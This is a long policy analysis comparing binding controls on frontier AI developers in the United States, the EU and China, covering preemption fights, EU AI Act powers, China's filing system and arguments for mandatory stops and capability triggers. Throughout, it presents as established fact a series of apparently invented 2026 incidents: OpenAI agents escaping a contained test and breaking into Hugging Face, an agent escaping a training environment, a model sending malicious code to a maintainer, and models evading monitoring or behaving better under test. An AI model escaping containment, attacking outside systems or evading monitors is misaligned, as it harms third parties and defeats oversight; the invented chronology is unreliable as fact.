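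### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In 2025, President Trump's allies in Congress tried twice to override state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision proposed for the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left that provision out as well.

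Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and, as far as federal law allows, to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for ways to use existing statutes to override state rules.

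The order cannot itself cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the clause refers to the Constitution, treaties and laws of the United States, and an executive order is none of these. An agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress has given the agency that power.

In *Medellin v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum did not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals. A president who claimed to preempt state AI laws without Congress would also fall into Justice Jackson's third category, because Congress had considered preempting them and declined.

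The Justice Department therefore needs other grounds to defeat a state law. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce because the law affects how a company develops models everywhere. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from confined pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A free speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. California could reply that facts about a model's safety are closer to ordinary product information.

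The order did not stop states from passing laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and California added its auditing laws in September 2026. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own if they are at least substantially equivalent, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The White House could therefore create a standard to replace this one duty without defeating California in court, though it would need to ask developers for at least as much information.

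### States as national-security regulators

California has more practical influence than most states because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its courts can order these companies to produce records or change their practices, including during internal testing. New York can regulate developers that do business in the state, but an order to withdraw a model there might leave it available elsewhere.

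State officials have no general right to classified information, and President Trump's June order does not give them the results of the classified federal tests. California could use its proposed shutdown power without knowing that US intelligence agencies had found that a model was more dangerous than it appeared, or that a federal agency was using the model to defend its networks. California would need an agreement with the federal government to receive such information, and relations between the two are poor.

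Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets up a state laboratory to test models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs more capacity for evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Independent assessors under SB 813 could provide some of the expertise for evaluation, but they would depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

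States also cannot run an export-control system. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma. A state could perhaps order a local developer to withhold a model from everyone on safety grounds, but it could not decide which countries may receive the weights. It also could not do much about the foreign open-weight models that attackers used in the autumn.

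States can contribute information if it reaches officials able to act on it. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, although its annual public summary must leave out anything that would endanger national security. Arnold and Llerena criticise other state laws for restricting what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal use. Those assessments are among the most likely places for early signs of a dangerous model to appear, but they do little for national security if they stay in an Illinois state office.

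## Standing powers in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both had binding rules for AI developers before the intrusions of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024. The Act leaves enforcement against developers of general-purpose models to the European Commission, the EU's executive. China's main rules come from administrative agencies.

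### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for these developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

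The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and it can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which it may need to do for efficiently trained models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its December 2024 model, V3, that imply that training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.

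The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of systemic-risk models four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for dangerous behaviour
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
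- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The Commission counts "cyber offense" and "loss of control" among the systemic risks, according to Fortune (2026). The Act therefore covered the kinds of danger that appeared in tests in July, although lawyers disagree about whether it covered the tests themselves.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details the Act's requirements, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. California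 officials saw no duty to report it under SB 53.

### The Commission's powers

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so the EU depended on Anthropic's cooperation when the company announced Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, as saying that complying with information requests and giving access to models would become mandatory in August.

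The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and penalty proceedings work. The Commission adopted it on July 20, the day before OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. Together with the Act, it gives the Commission five main tools:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Information request** | Demand documents and answers | It must state its purpose and a deadline |
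| **Evaluation** | Test a model itself or through independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| **Corrective measures** | Tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| **Interim measures** | Keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
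| **Fine** | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach is intentional or negligent, and the company has had a chance to respond |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its weights, its source code and the same internal access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. US testers have much less access under President Trump's June order, because they see only what a developer chooses to share.

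Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets a developer avoid a corrective measure by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the developer ignored them, the Commission could reopen proceedings and fine it, whereas Anthropic's June promises to the US Commerce Department are voluntary.

Once a company's turnover passes €500 million, 3% of it is more than €15 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a company for failing to provide information properly, so refusing to cooperate with an inquiry can itself lead to a fine.

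The Commission's power to take interim measures comes closest to the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, but it requires evidence of a breach as well as a danger. The Commission could not use this power against a developer that had followed every rule, even if its model was too dangerous to sell. It could more easily use the power against a developer that had skipped a required risk assessment.

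### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

The European Commission says it held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model by a simple majority vote, and an alert allows the Commission to demand information or evaluate the model.

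By mid-October, the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered, among other topics, whether the companies ran models in environments that the models could not escape.

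The Commission later asked for more detail, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The number of incidents is also at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

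On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening a formal investigation would not establish that either company broke the law. Before fining either company, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing.

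The AI Office also has limited staff for these inquiries. Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of its 140 employees work on safety. Access to a model's weights is of little use to the Commission without people who can run difficult tests on them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, European advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

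### The research exemption

The intrusions happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the EU AI Act. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's introductory text confirms that this includes research aimed at making a product. Article 2 separately excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

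The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

This argument is strongest for the unreleased research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for a model that European customers could already use when the developer tested it, because the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. In Anthropic's case, the Commission would need to establish which Claude models were involved in each incident and whether they were on the EU market at the time.

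People familiar with the Commission's plans reply that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before any sale. The companies could answer that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and that the developer must then look back at risks from its development.

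Under an exception in Article 2, the Act covers "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The escape of OpenAI's agents fits that definition poorly, even though they attacked real computers, because OpenAI had planned a contained test.

The Commission's strongest case may therefore concern how the companies manage risk in general. Both sell models in the EU and have continuing duties for them. If a test of an unreleased prototype exposed weak monitoring that also affected a commercial model, the Commission could investigate the commercial model without having to show that the Act covered the test.

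The duties applied in July, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission gained its power to impose fines only afterwards. The companies could also argue, then, that a fine for conduct before August 2 would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid that objection by showing that a failure continued after that date.

### The exclusion for national security

Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France or Germany can therefore set its own rules for a model that its intelligence service uses, and the Commission has no say over those rules.

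The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a developer sells a model to both the public and an army, the Act still applies to the public version. The Commission can also act against hacking risks in civilian products, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security.

The exclusion does affect what the Commission knows. The Commission regulates a national-security risk but has no intelligence service of its own, and member states decide what classified information to share with it. The NSA could help the White House assess Fable 5 within a day. By contrast, the Commission might not receive the evidence it needed to order interim measures, even if a European intelligence agency learned that a hostile state was using a model.

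### Foreign developers and open-weight models

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This gives the Commission leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have many European customers. But an order to withdraw a model would apply only in the EU, so the company could keep running the model in California and selling it elsewhere.

The Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork unless they carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. A Chinese developer that publishes a model in Europe capable enough to carry systemic risk therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. The EU would find it harder to collect a fine from a developer with no staff, customers or money there, and a recall would not remove copies already downloaded.

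### China's filing system

China made its rules faster than the EU did. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. The EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's April 2021 proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models.

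The CAC and six other agencies issued the measures under existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. The measures are therefore binding executive action under delegated authority, like US export-control regulations. Chinese companies have less chance of overturning a decision in court, however, because China's courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

The main control applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Before launch, a company normally goes through three stages:

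1. It assesses the service's security and prepares documents on its training data, its filters and its test results.
2. It submits these to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews them and may test the service.
3. The national CAC makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list.

Officials call this a filing, but it works like a licence because the company has to wait for approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds an app on an approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

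#### What the assessment measures

The assessment mainly concerns what a chatbot tells the public. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including challenges to the socialist system, discrimination, infringement of others' rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. It requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. To prevent excessive censorship, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of legitimate questions.

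These tests reveal little about a model's hacking skill. The 2024 standard listed malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might deceive people or copy themselves as risks for developers to watch, but it set no pass mark for any of them. A company could pass by training its chatbot to refuse requests for malware, and the regulator would still not know how well the underlying model could hack.

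Most later changes also concerned content. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A national standard based largely on the 2024 tests took effect that November. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026, to add an article calling for stronger monitoring of AI risks and safety supervision. The article gives agencies a clearer statutory basis for future rules but does not create a test for dangerous capabilities. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses cyberattacks and loss of control in more detail but is only guidance.

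#### Open weights and software flaws

The 2023 measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China and do not specifically restrict the publication of model weights. A Chinese laboratory can release a model for anyone to download, but a company that uses the same model in a public chatbot in China must go through the filing process. The system therefore does little to stop foreign attackers from using Chinese open-weight models.

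China has more direct control over the security flaws that AI systems find. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone from giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer with a model like Mythos could warn Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows, but could not share the details with a foreign bank that used Windows. The rules also give the state early knowledge of unpatched flaws. Microsoft warned in 2022 that this could help Chinese government hackers.

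#### Foreign models and internal tests

The CAC can ask other agencies to block a foreign service that breaks the rules, but blocking protects only users in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese regulators could not use the filing system to inspect the models behind the July intrusions.

China's 2023 measures would not necessarily have caught a similar failure at a Chinese laboratory either, because they exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The EU has a similar exclusion, but the Chinese measures have no equivalent of Article 55's duty to deal with risks from development.

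China's general rules on cyber incidents would cover part of the gap. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's position would have had to report a sufficiently serious break-in well before anyone knew that an AI agent was responsible. The authorities could then have warned other targets, but they could not have stopped the attack without first tracing it to the laboratory.

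## Arguments for and against mandatory controls

The EU and China both bind frontier developers by law. In the United States, the federal testing framework and the September accord remain voluntary. People who agree that frontier models can be dangerous still disagree about whether to make such controls compulsory. Reporting an incident takes some staff time, while stopping a model can cut off millions of users, so a good objection to mandatory stops may not justify opposing mandatory reporting.

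### When stopping a model is worth the cost

Stopping a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do without it. As a rough test, it pays if

**p × L × (1 − s) > C**

Here p is the chance of serious misuse during the period when the model would be suspended, L is the loss from that misuse, s is the share of that loss that attackers would cause anyway with other tools, and C is the cost of the suspension.

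All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that p is 2%, L is $10 billion and C is $100 million. The expected loss is $200 million, but the amount a suspension would prevent depends on s:

| s | Loss prevented | Worth $100 million? | Value of p needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | $20 million | No | 10% |
| **0.5** | $100 million | Breaks even | 2% |
| **0.2** | $160 million | Yes | 1.25% |

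The model is the same in every row, so changing only the quality of the attackers' other tools is enough to reverse the answer. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implied that s was close to 1, while the NSA's reported view implied a much lower figure.

AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so attackers have the fewest substitutes for a suspended closed model just after a new skill appears. A suspension of a few weeks may be worthwhile then, but each further month prevents less harm as open-weight models catch up.

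The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. A government may reasonably pay more than $200 million to avoid a disaster that shuts down hospitals or power grids.

### Harm to people who did not accept the risk

One argument for mandatory controls is that powerful models can harm people other than the developers and customers who choose to use them and share the benefits. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, and the maintainer who received malicious code from Mythos 5 had no say in how AISI ran its test. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are a standard reason for regulation because a company that does not bear a loss has too little reason to prevent it.

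In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

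In the invented example, if s is 0.2 and the developer would pay for only a tenth of any damage, stopping the model would save the developer $16 million. If stopping it would also lose the developer $50 million in sales, the developer would keep it running, even though stopping it would prevent $160 million in damage to society at a cost of $100 million. The argument from outside harm is a reason not to leave the calculation to the developer, but it does not change any term in the formula.

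One argument against mandatory controls is that courts can make developers pay for harm afterwards, as Florida and California are now trying to do. Liability works less well for the largest losses, which may exceed what a company owns, and for attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model. Rules on testing or containment apply before any damage occurs.

Outsiders also benefit from these models, since Glasswing's partners repair software that everyone uses. But a bank may get safer software while an agent enters a different company's network, and the bank's gain does not compensate that company.

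### The cost of slowing down alone

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

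*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that no company or country can easily slow down by itself. The signatories feared that automated research could speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the results.

A developer that stops alone loses sales and may also permanently lose customers to a rival. If every developer must stop under the same conditions, most of the second loss disappears. A common rule therefore reduces what each developer loses by stopping, even if users lose just as much.

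AI companies have shown some restraint despite competition. On September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In late November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But each company chose when to stop and resume, and its rivals did not have to do the same. ABC News (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that acting on the September agreement would be harder than reaching it. Competitors that jointly hold back products may also face antitrust claims, which a legal duty to hold them back would help them avoid.

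An American law would not bind developers abroad, so it would solve only part of this problem. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but they did not ask for a particular limit. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Customers and officials who must rely on a company's own statements about its models cannot estimate p or s with much confidence. Anthropic accepts this, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see what happens there. The company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

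This would be an improvement, but Anthropic could end the arrangement, just as it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Evaluators who depend on an invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal right would protect them from losing access after an unwelcome finding.

Compulsory disclosures can still be inaccurate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, looked at how outsiders could check whether a developer had slowed down. Each company would log who ran each computing job, which model it involved and how many chip-hours it used, then publish the share of computing that went to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down.

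Dean and Larsen conclude that logs alone would not be reliable enough, because a company under pressure could disguise its research. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, small enough to detect a fall of that size. This figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has yet run at a frontier developer. Their analysis suggests that a law requiring companies to publish numbers would achieve little unless it also gave auditors access to the underlying records.

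### Developers that ask for rules

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the risks were too unclear for detailed legislation, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. He changed his position after Mythos Preview showed what a frontier model could do to software security, and his essay calls for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

OpenAI's statements are less definite. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that AI laboratories cannot handle the risks alone and should work more closely with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. However, the limits that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg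 Brockman, proposed on November 30 took the form of an agreement among laboratories. Constantin points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

When companies ask to be regulated, their requests deserve some suspicion. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A company's support for a rule shows that the company finds it acceptable, but doesn't show that the rule protects the public.

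The details of Anthropic's proposals support both views of its motives. The draft bill it circulated in October would have let evaluators certify themselves and barred states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. But since June, Anthropic has asked for duties on large developers to begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

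### Attackers' other tools

R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that the June export order was futile. It said the jailbreak that alarmed officials also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government put no similar control on that model. It added that export controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can count and trace, whereas an online model has no serial number and an American user can forward its answers to someone abroad.

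Open-weight models strengthen the argument because no government can recall them. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and American businesses increasingly rely on them. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report finding that start-ups and large companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

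Strict controls on American models could speed up this shift. A business that loses a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, has a reason to prefer one it can run on its own computers, where nobody else can switch it off.

The chairs nevertheless called the dependence a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The first recommendation would be a binding control on organisations that use the models, so a government could enforce it at home even when the developer is in China. It would not stop attackers, who can download the same files without permission.

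The case for controls is weaker for skills that other tools also provide. The NCSC found that the autumn's attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so stopping one leading model would have prevented few of those attacks. But in April, Anthropic knew of no other generally available model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Controlling its release could have delayed attacks that were not yet possible with any substitute.

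### Defenders' loss of access

Defenders use the same models as attackers, so a suspension can cause harm as well as prevent it. AI Village, which has organised public tests of AI safeguards at the hacker conference DEF CON, argued in June that the export order had made software less safe. According to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, attackers are exploiting flaws sooner and sooner after they are reported, and independent and open-source developers depend on AI coding agents to keep up. Many of these developers are not US citizens.

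This harm should be counted in C, the cost of suspension. In the invented example, suspending the model was worthwhile when s was 0.2, because it prevented $160 million of damage and cost $100 million. If defenders without the model failed to stop attacks that caused another $70 million of damage, the cost would rise to $170 million and the suspension would no longer be worthwhile.

An exemption for defenders, such as Glasswing or the Commerce Department's list of approved Mythos 5 users, can reduce the problem. But such lists tend to favour large companies and public agencies, which officials already know. The volunteers AI Village was worried about, who maintain small but widely used programs, are harder to find and vet.

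The objection is weak against most other controls. A duty to report incidents, secure model weights or admit auditors does not take tools away from anyone. Testing before release does delay defenders' access, but testers could let vetted security teams use the model during testing.

### Competition with China

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and have a reputation for long queues (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

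Delays from government review matter more when the United States is racing China. The United States leads in frontier AI by months, the lead has military as well as commercial value, and Chinese developers would not have to wait for an American agency. Industry leaders used this argument successfully in May. According to R Street, Trump dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after they warned that it would slow the country down against China, and the final order allows 30 days. Senator Ted Cruz has also long argued that light regulation is the way to win the race. In 2025, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

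The original 90-day review would have taken up between about two fifths and three quarters of AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months. That is a serious delay if nothing else can happen during the review, but a much smaller one if a developer can give testers a nearly finished model and keep working on it.

Amodei wants mandatory testing, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, and he wants tighter chip export controls to keep China behind. His disagreement with Sacks is therefore about how much testing would reduce that lead. Some binding rules would also protect the lead, such as Amodei's proposed requirement that developers secure their model weights. A stolen model would give a rival months of progress at once.

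Cruz is less opposed to legal duties for developers than his earlier bill suggests. Despite the risk from China, he has negotiated this year over a Senate draft that would create a duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

R Street also uses the China argument against sudden orders, which give other countries a reason to build their own models or buy them elsewhere. Clear rules set in advance would do less of this damage than an equally strict emergency order.

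### The burden on smaller developers

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. For example, a hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion a year and 10% for one with $50 million. If the smaller company leaves the market, customers have less choice and a few large developers gain market power. This loss of competition is a long-term part of C in the formula and is hard to estimate.

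Lawmakers usually exempt companies below a certain size, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. But a small company can train a dangerous model, and more of them will be able to if training becomes cheaper. The government could instead apply basic testing and security rules to any developer with a sufficiently capable model and pay for small developers' tests.

Voluntary schemes also favour established companies, because a large company can assign more staff to winning early access as one of the June order's "trusted partners".

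### Choosing a legal trigger

A binding rule has to specify which models it covers and what counts as compliance, and both are hard to define. AI Village notes that determined attackers can get past the safeguards of any current language model. A law that required perfect resistance to jailbreaks would either block every frontier model or leave officials to decide which ones to punish.

Amodei, who wants mandatory tests, concedes much of this objection. Anthropic has its own voluntary safety policy, and he writes that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can correct its own policy quickly, but legislation is much harder to change.

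Most existing laws identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this approach was becoming less reliable because developers were turning to ways of improving models other than pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One such method is to give a model more computing power to reason before it answers.

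On December 4, 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the count includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might still be above the threshold.

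#### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose that the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability qᵢ at each of N positions. Then:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

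perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better. Pachocki regards progress on this measure as central to progress in AI because a model must learn a great deal about the world to predict text well.

In their November 30 post, Altman and Brockman proposed a series of limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but gave no number for it. They also called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

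#### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a developer rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal reports these figures:

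| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 |

A law that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

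Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could, with almost no downside, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report.

His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase the risk it was meant to control. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

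Comparing laboratories by perplexity is also difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the figures, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that they depend on the training data and on how a company divides text into pieces. A regulator would need a common test and would have to keep its text secret so that developers could not train on it.

#### What the measure can still do

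Independent research supports Kaplan's first point, though it doesn't show that pretraining loss is useless. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that models with the same loss tend to perform similarly on practical tasks, but that the relationship is far from absolute.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models gained ability 52% as fast when perplexity stayed the same as the leading open-weight models did, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. That would still be a large effect for a limit on a single measure, but too small to rely on alone.

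Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the figures. These measures are more closely related than loss to the dangers that worry governments, but they also depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

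The choice of trigger matters more when the control it activates is severe. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a laboratory that reached a limit would have to stop until it could prove its safeguards were adequate, so a poor measure could have held back GPT-4.5 for months while o3 went ahead. If reaching the limit only brought in outside testers, they would have done some unnecessary work on GPT-4.5, and a second trigger based on ability could have sent them to o3 as well. Officials would need evidence about p and s for a particular model before ordering it off the market, and neither its perplexity nor its training computation can provide that evidence.

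## How executive action and legislation compare as routes to control

A government that wants to bind frontier AI developers can use existing laws or ask the legislature for a new one. In the United States, executive action also rests mainly on statutes, so the practical choice is between applying an old, general law to frontier models, as the Commerce Department did in June, and passing a new law written for them.

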